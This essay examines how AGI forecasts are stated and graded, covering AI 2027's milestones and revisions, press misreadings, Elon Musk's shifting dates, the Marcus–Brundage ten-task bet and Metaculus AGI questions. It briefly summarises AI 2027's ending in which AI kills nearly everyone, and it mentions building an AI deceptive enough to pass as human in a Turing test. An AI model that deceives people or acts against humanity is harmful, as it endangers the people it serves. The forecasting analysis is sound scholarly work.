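Among those who warn that AGI may come soon, the AI Futures Project has come closest to meeting all three elements of the standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, leads the small nonprofit. Its scenario *AI 2027*, released on 3 April 2025, came with defined milestones and probability distributions for when they would arrive, and the group has kept a public record of its revisions since. Several newspapers still treated the scenario as a firm prediction for 2027, and later reported that Kokotajlo had moved the date later.

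### What the authors published

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They wrote a story with specific dates about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down enough to make its AI safe. A side panel tracks numerical forecasts as the reader scrolls, and supplements explain the reasoning behind them.

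AI Futures Project's *About Us* also offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The authors said they would love to bet against anyone who disagreed. Someone who wanted to keep a claim vague would have little reason to make such offers.

The original forecast centered on the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that outperforms human engineers at the coding involved in AI research. Later updates use these milestones, from easiest to hardest:

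| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
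| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human |

The AC is somewhat easier to reach than the SC. When the authors give a date for AGI, they mean TED-AI.

These definitions are more precise than "powerful AI" or "a legitimate AI researcher", but an adjudicator would still have trouble applying them. Two of them depend on a choice that companies may never face. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked how the authors would know that the AC had arrived, since there might never be a clear point at which companies preferred to lay off their engineers.

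Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can also mislead readers. Eli Lifland, who led the work on the timelines model, told AXRP in early 2026 that his median was about 2032 for the AC and 2035 for TED-AI. His median for the gap between them was only about 1.25 years, not the three years that those dates suggest. The time to the AC and the time from there to TED-AI each have a small chance of being very long, which makes the median of their total longer than the sum of their medians.

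### Why the story takes place in 2027

The team began writing in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have been "a pretty large amount of work", and that basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

The authors' distributions had long tails of later dates, so a story set in the modal year was bound to be faster than their median forecasts. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, told readers at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, to think of it as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". That would mean about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

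Some forecasters expected much later dates than Kokotajlo. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder (SC) was 2030, although the two versions of the group's model gave 2027 and 2028. He had added time because he thought the model might be wrong or incomplete. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected the SC to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. A story in which the SC arrives on one date could not show this disagreement.

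A scenario can mislead readers about events as well as dates. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. AI 2027 includes some unlikely events to try to allow for this, and Lifland thinks it should probably have included more.

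### How the medians moved

The table combines the history that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 with its later updates. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians had moved by a year and a half, so the April figures for TED-AI were calculated by subtracting that amount.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
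| January 2024 | AGI (TED-AI) | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | AGI (TED-AI) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
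| April 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) |

Comparing the medians requires the second column, because they are not all for the same milestone. Lifland became less optimistic about the pace of coding automation, even though his median looks unchanged. It was 2030 for the SC in April 2025 and mid-2030 for the AC, an easier milestone, a year later.

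Kokotajlo and Lifland usually explained why they had changed their forecasts. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the timelines model. In April 2026 both men moved their forecasts earlier because METR's trend had sped up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an AC would need to succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person three years, and he cut that requirement to one year.

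The November revision was the largest of 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast earns a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. METR's range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast's error may have been smaller.

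The authors had published the earlier distribution, so they and anyone else could say how badly it had done. In August, Lifland wrote that his 2030 median for the SC looked "more right" than the old model's December 2028 date, but by November he expected the SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027.

The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had not previously made clear whether its forecasts assumed development at full technical speed. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but some authors were explicitly assuming no such delays. The forecasts in the earlier rows of the table may therefore be for a slightly different question from those in the later rows.

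### Grading the predictions for 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by estimating a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out, and the scenario had valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

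OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

The authors estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and used that figure to adjust its dates. The year 2027 runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved this window to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

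The 65% depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to combine results within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58–66%.

A hypothetical example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose progress on the seven computing predictions was at 100% of the predicted pace, and progress on the other eight, which are spread over four categories, was at 55%. The average of all 15 predictions is 76%, but the average of the five categories is 64%.

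The authors had a good reason to use categories. They are mainly uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will buy, so seven forecasts of that amount shouldn't make up nearly half the grade. Using categories also made the scenario look less accurate, which suggests they didn't choose the method to flatter themselves. But a rule fixed at publication would have removed the choice, and without one, a less scrupulous grader could have headlined 84%.

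The measured pace of progress also depended on the baseline. Coding time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model in which the SC arrived in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors originally graphed. They acknowledged that this curve contained an error and reported both results.

The grades for the story's qualitative claims are less firm. The authors judged most of the claims to be on pace but conceded that one passage, about the documents companies use to specify a model's behavior, was already true when they published it. One reader gave them only a B− or B for predicting that companies would update models "frequently", because they never said how often. The authors graded their own work, as OpenAI did with its research intern. Unlike OpenAI, they had published the predictions beforehand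 and put the quantitative grades in a public spreadsheet, so a skeptic can redo the calculation.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they were combined, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. These numbers aren't strictly comparable with February's because the project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 computing predictions, most of which had done well. Its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The project wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure than the survey it used, but still counted the miss. The scenario had China bringing its AI companies together into one national effort by mid-2026, and the project judged that this had not happened.

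Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. AI's contribution to research had been one of the areas furthest behind the scenario. The measure is important, but it is only one and depends on METR's estimate, so it doesn't replace the August grade.

### What the newspapers reported

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), and several newspapers reported that the predicted date had moved later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc. said an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" was now changing his timeline. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The first version of the group's reply, published on 27 January 2026, also listed a Washington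 Post article titled "The world has a few more years".

Inc.'s headline misstated the date as well as the authors' confidence. AI 2027 puts the jump in AI capabilities in 2027, but even in the ending where humanity dies, the deaths come in 2030.

The authors sorted the mistakes into three groups:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of reaching a milestone in 2027.
- Some compared the old modal year with a new median, or with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median. This last figure is a single run of the model, and it can differ a lot from the median of many runs with varied inputs.
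- Some treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's. They came from Lifland's inputs, as a note beside them said.

These mistakes made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years. Lifland told AXRP that the modal year was still around 2028 or 2029. Comparing the old mode of 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median gives an apparent delay of nearly four years. Comparing it with Lifland's median of January 2035, and attributing that median to Kokotajlo, gives more than seven.

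The group wrote to each publication's contact address. According to a reply on the forum copy of the AI Futures Project post, only one publication answered, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article. A commenter suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors, which would probably have worked better. Within three months of the correction, both men's medians for AGI had moved earlier by about a year and a half, so the delay the newspapers had reported was already partly out of date.

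### The title, the scenario or the press

The authors accept part of the blame. They called the comparison of mode with median wrong but "tricky", because they had not displayed their old medians or new mode very prominently. Lifland told AXRP that timelines drew more attention than the group had expected, partly because of the name *AI 2027*. He thought the effect was good overall because many people began to take seriously the idea that AGI could arrive quickly, but some fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median.

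The title seems to have been the most avoidable reason the forecast was reported as one year. A scenario has to date its events, but it doesn't have to be named after one of those dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues published their probabilities but used the earliest of their summary years in the title. They didn't add a note to the scenario's front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians were later, until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

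A better front page would probably not have been enough, though. That note and the notice that the website's default dates were Lifland's were already in place when the newspapers wrote about the new model, and the reporters who mixed up the figures could have checked both. The website now uses Kokotajlo's forecast as the default, which prevents that mix-up without requiring anyone to read a note. Putting three cumulative probabilities beside the title might have helped in the same way, but a log cannot ensure that reporters quote all three.

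The forecasters then did something similar themselves in a November 2026 post whose title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they call the SAR only "likely" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially, and give TED-AI about an even chance of arriving before 2028. Nine days later, the defense publication Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a more cautious headline, which said that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

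Even a careful critic shortened the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quoted the 35–65% range and defined TED-AI correctly, but then wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." That summary turns roughly even odds into a prediction and replaces TED-AI with superintelligence, which the forecast defines as considerably harder to reach. Tadepalli's own objection also depends on the difference between milestones. He argues that METR's report is evidence about how soon AI can automate AI research, but not about whether such an AI would soon match experts in other fields, where progress may depend on slow data collection. If he is right, the evidence from Anthropic supports the forecast's date for the SAR much better than its odds for TED-AI, and a report that gives only the year 2027 omits that difference.

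## Elon Musk's moving date and Gary Marcus's skeptical claims

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, tends to give a new AGI date without mentioning his previous one, whereas the AI Futures Project published its old dates along with its new ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Musk's most persistent critics, doubts that current AI methods will lead to AGI. Marcus helped write some of the most specific tests in the debate, but he has also dismissed forecasts without giving a probability of his own. A disclosure standard would apply equally to both men's claims.

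### Musk's forecasts

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the two statements and concluded that Musk had essentially just pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027.

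But the milestone also changed. "Smarter than any one human" could mean smarter overall, on most tests or on every test. The newer wording covers every digital task, so one persistent weakness would keep the milestone from being met, but it excludes physical work. Musk could say in 2027 that the old milestone had arrived a little late and that the new one was always meant to be harder. He may instead have been postponing the same event, as Marcus assumes.

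Musk's other forecasts use still more milestones. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) gives several, and Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that collects and grades public forecasts, gives another. In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged his 2029 date for AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

| Statement | Milestone | Date | Confidence |
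|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms humans at everything | About 2030 to 2040 | Expected |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Later would surprise him |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | "My guess", "probably" |
| 2025 | "Smarter than any human at anything" | 2025, otherwise 2026 | "May", then "for sure" |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026 | Could happen |
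| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | "Will" |
| September 2026 | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 "at the latest" | "Will" |

Musk's predicted date moved 24 months later in the almost 29 months between April 2024 and August 2026. In April 2024, he also predicted that AI would exceed all of humanity combined in five years. According to The Sociable, he still put this five years away at Davos in January 2026.

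In April 2024, a log would have required Musk only to specify a test for "smarter than any one human", name someone to judge it, and give probabilities for a few dates instead of saying "probably". In January 2026, he would have had to note below that entry whether he considered the prediction met or missed, and in August, whether the digital-work milestone replaced it.

Musk's 2024 forecast was harder to grade because it specified no test. Taylor marked it "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate, while AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it simply as missed. Musk's 2025 forecast, which expires at the end of December 2026, is the easiest of his to score because the words "for sure" leave no doubt about the probability.

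### Printing the old date beside the new one

In September, Marcus complained mainly that most reporters pass on Musk's predictions without questioning them, a style he calls "CEO said a thing". His example was a report in The Information on Musk's forecasts for humanoid robots. It explained why Musk wanted to build the robots, but Marcus thought it should also have examined Musk's record on timelines and his motive for making such projections.

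The part about the record would be a workable press norm. Reporters covering a new date would also print the speaker's earlier dates and what each one was for. A reporter could write, "Musk, who said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025, now expects it to be superhuman at all digital work by the end of 2027." The reporter could do this without taking a view on whether Musk is trying to raise Tesla's share price, as Marcus suspects.

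Some outlets already report Musk's earlier predictions alongside his new ones, though not consistently. In April 2024, Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says AI Technology Will Be Smarter Than 'Any Human'* included his 2023 forecast, and Gizmodo put the new guess in a list of his past predictions. The satirical site MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026) records deadlines and outcomes for 94 of his claims, so a reporter can find many old dates quickly. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, mentioned in its coverage of the August claim that Musk had made aggressive predictions before, but gave no dates. Three weeks later, Mehta included Musk's dates from 2017, 2024 and January 2026 in the same paper.

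Even then, Mehta misread the dates, writing that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking" and that in January he had "moved the date forward again", when Musk had delayed it from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Musk's dates did get much earlier between 2017 and 2024, but they have been slipping later since. Reporters should therefore list the years and say which way the date moved.

A list of missed dates can also leave readers too skeptical. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, while most other forecasters had expected progress to be too slow. He suggests that reading the leaders' six months as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. A fair version of the norm would cover correct forecasts as well as missed ones, and would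 apply to skeptics too.

Marcus also credits Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* for challenging Musk and Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker* for challenging Sam Altman. He is less fair to Altman, who had told an interviewer that a year earlier he hadn't expected to be on a short path to superintelligence, but now thought it might happen. Marcus objected that Altman had claimed 13 months earlier that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. Those statements concern different milestones, and Altman had at least acknowledged changing his mind.

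### The ten tasks

Marcus's best contribution to disclosure is a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Judges whom both accept will decide the outcome. They can count a task as achieved even if nobody has attempted it, provided it is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

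| Task | Usable criteria? | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Mostly, if judges write the questions beforehand | Open |
| 2. Answer questions about new novels, including what the text only implies | Yes, on the same condition | Perhaps feasible since 2025 |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with no invented facts | Partly: judges can check facts, but "engaging" is a matter of taste | Open |
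| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Partly: no list of games or firm time limit | Open |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Partly: invented cases are easy to find, but persuasiveness needs a judge | Open |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Partly: the length is clear, but "reliably" has no number | Size reached on some tasks, reliability behind |
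| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost unaided | No | Open |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | No | Open |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries almost unaided | No | Major theorems, but human involvement is disputed ground |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Yes: 20 successes on 20 papers | Probably close or already feasible |

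"Open" marks the tasks that recent results in mathematics and software don't settle.

The proof task has the clearest test, and it is severe. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and it would need to succeed on about 97% to have even odds. The test also does not specify how many extra pages of background the system may have to read.

AI can now write very long formal proofs. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis filled about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. But the bet requires AI to translate proofs that people have already written, and the software can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original. For the Riemann hypothesis, people could compare the statement with a version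 that mathematicians had vetted. For another November proof, Anthropic left the comparison to AI readers. The judges of the bet will need to decide who will make this comparison for the 20 papers.

The coding task is harder to judge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years, provided that the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It forecast 90% reliability only on tasks that take people hours or days. The length of 10,000 lines is therefore no obstacle, but the requirements to work "reliably" and produce "bug-free" code may be. The task also allows for a non-expert user, who may not be able to provide an easy way to check the program.

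The dispute over Nobel-caliber discoveries is likely to be about the phrase "little or no human involvement". The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis. In a November result on the Standard Model of particle physics, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. A proposed quantum theory of gravity, also developed with Astra, would better fit "paradigm-shifting" if it is right, but VentureBeat reported that physicists were still contesting it.

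Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not assess each task separately, but gave examples such as invented facts and Pulitzer-worthy novels. Taylor had already judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading test in 2025, and a task counts under the bet if AI could do it, even if no one has demonstrated it. One or two tasks now seems a better minimum than zero, with code as a possible third.

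Brundage could still lose. Marcus and Brundage describe four tasks as ordinary, two as expert-level and four as the limit of what the best people can do. AI must complete at least two of the hardest four to reach eight, so even if it completes the proof task, it would also need to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. One reader commented that these are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. In early 2025, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that was before most of the progress described here.

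The bet is weaker evidence of Marcus's beliefs than of Brundage's. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to think the odds fair, while Marcus would need to be only 9% sure. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, so readers know his milestone but not the probability he assigns to it.

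### "Pure fantasy"

In the summer of 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year. That July, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Marcus and Davis (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, praised the result but called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy", arguing that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996.

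A year later, on 19 July 2026, AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. In November, AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately produced proofs that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ. That question, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, dates from 1979.

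Schmidt spoke before the Olympiad, so a strict grader might say the Jacobian result came slightly after his deadline. "World-class" is undefined, and someone could reserve it for a system that chooses which questions are worth asking. Still, neither point justifies the phrase "pure fantasy". Marcus and Davis were right about AI's record up to 2025 but gave that record too much weight when judging the following year.

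Many others shared Marcus and Davis's skepticism. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. Marcus and Davis's "pure fantasy" would score 0.98 if it meant a 1% chance, but they never said it did.

One badly wrong prediction is not enough to judge Marcus's record either. The blogger davegoldblatt evaluated 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Many claims about AI are not forecasts, however, so the overall result is weak evidence of how well he predicts dates.

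### How skeptical claims stay vague

Saying AGI is "nowhere near" is as vague as saying it is "close". Wadhwa and Marcus wrote in 2022 that Musk had misled the public about "how far we still have to go", which could mean five years or fifty. Andrew Ng's "decades away or longer", which Taylor lists among the forecasts from 2025, is better because it rules out the next ten years.

"Not with current methods" is harder to define. In *A brief update*, Marcus wrote in 2025 that his founding idea, that scaling up large language models would not bring AGI, had gone mainstream. But developers now do much more than enlarge the models. Todd counts four sources of progress: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. If a system that combined all four reached AGI, Marcus could say that it wasn't pure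 scaling, and his opponents could say that it was still a language model. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a claim that is easier to disprove, also in Taylor's list, that large language models won't represent the leading edge of AI for more than a decade.

Other skeptics change the test after AI passes it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game". The skeptic denies ever having doubted that AI could do the latest thing, then asks to be told when it can do the next one. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

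People can honestly change their test when an AI's success shows them that the task needed less general ability than they had thought. After one of the mathematical results, Marcus argued that success on "highly verifiable problems" need not carry over to everything else. The gap Redwood Research describes between easily checked tasks and reliable work gives that argument some support. A skeptic who takes this view should say which earlier test no longer counts and why. To his credit, Marcus has kept the ten tasks public since 2024 and marked the clarification to the proof task as a clarification.

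Marcus's claim about scaling could be rewritten as follows. The milestone is passing eight of the ten tasks, with the tests and judges fixed in advance. "Current methods" means that the first system to pass is built around a large language model, even if it also uses reinforcement learning or tools such as proof checkers. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| By the end of | Milestone reached by any method | Milestone reached by current methods |
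|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 8% |
| 2035 | 50% | 15% |

A skeptic with these numbers thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 and, if it has come by then, a 70% chance that it came from something other than current methods. If a new kind of system passes in 2029, the skeptic's 2030 forecast scores a poor 0.64 on the date but an excellent 0.006 on the method. A skeptic who had said only "not with current methods" could claim the second result without admitting the first.

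### Who carries the burden of proof?

Skeptics can reply that they don't need to provide such a table, because the burden of proof lies on whoever predicts the event. Marcus and Davis reasoned this way about the Olympiad systems. They saw "little reason to take on faith" that the techniques would work on other problems, since the companies had not explained how the systems worked. Someone who uses a date to seek investment or new laws should give reasons for it, and a critic can point out that the reasons are bad without proposing another date.

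That defense covers doubting a claim but not denying it. Saying "Schmidt hasn't shown this" makes no prediction, whereas calling a claim "pure fantasy" implies that the event won't happen within the year. People also act on denials. A government that puts off preparing because it believes AGI is decades away is relying on a forecast as much as one that hurries. Giving a probability is also much easier than proving a case, since a skeptic can write "under 5% by the end of 2027" without having to explain how AGI would eventually be built.

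Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. He gave no probability, but the number and deadline were enough for Taylor to grade the prediction, and Taylor graded it as correct.

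## Metaculus questions and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract: can AGI be made a checkable milestone?

Marcus and Brundage wrote their ten tests for a private bet. Two other attempts to make AGI a checkable milestone involved many more people or much more money. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has two questions about the arrival of general AI, each with about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. The questions rely on detailed written criteria, several of which are now out of date. OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which payments and rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. They planned to rely on a panel of experts, then rewrote the contract so that nobody would have to decide whether AGI had arrived.

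### What the Metaculus questions require

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters when a single AI system would meet four conditions. A second question drops "weakly" from the title and sets four harder conditions, listed in full in a copy on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The second question requires one unified system that could, for example, explain its reasoning on a test, so a developer can't bundle several specialized programs. Two of the conditions are Turing tests, in which judges converse with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which.

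| Question | Condition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed; the contest no longer runs |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Weakly general | Match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages | Met |
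| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Apparently not shown |
| General | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No test seems to be planned |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given robot hardware and written instructions | Not shown |
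| General | Average 90% on a large set of multiple-choice exams, known as MMLU | Probably met |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably feasible, but companies now favor harder tests |

In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick reviewed the weaker list of conditions and found that AI had met all but the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. It is debatable whether AI has passed the list's Turing test, which requires the equivalent of winning the Loebner Prize's silver medal. That yearly chatbot contest last ran in 2019, so someone now has to decide what counts as equivalent. Metaculus's administrators interpreted the condition as requiring well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rated it the hardest of the four conditions because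 it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the AI fail.

The longer Turing test has no organizer. When a trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* asked when such tests would take place, another replied that none seemed to be planned and doubted that it would be wise to build an AI that deceptive. A company would have to train a model to pass as human, which few customers want. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) does at least set a pass mark. Half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, who are all trying to stop it from passing. In October 2025, forecasters expected an AI to pass in May 2029.

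The model car condition is probably the furthest from being met, although robot control is improving quickly. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Anthropic gave its models with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of them alone, and people working with it needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one in under ten minutes. The exception involved repositioning a ball, which is much simpler than assembling a model car. In the later *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026), language models control a robotic arm and a simulated humanoid, which are closer to what the condition needs.

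Metaculus has also changed the wording. Manifold's copy of the general question requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average, but a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has only the average. An early version of the SAT condition allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a later one has no such limit. The SAT change was sensible, since outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data. But forecasts made before and after these changes are about slightly different questions, so a log should record the criteria on the day of the forecast.

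The general question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the conditions, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it could, or the question's author and two AI experts he picks can decide by majority vote. The second route lets a company skip building the car, but it gives a large say to the developers, who have the most to gain. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if confirmation comes much later. A forecaster can therefore reasonably think the date has already passed while the question is still open.

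### What the forecasts measure

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. At that time, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

In October 2025 those medians were 17 October 2027 and June 2033. The general date has since moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the weaker one has moved by only six weeks. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the community once put weakly general AI at January 2026, so that date has moved later during rapid progress. The most likely explanation is that forecasters are now mostly guessing when somebody will choose to run an old video game and recreate a defunct contest.

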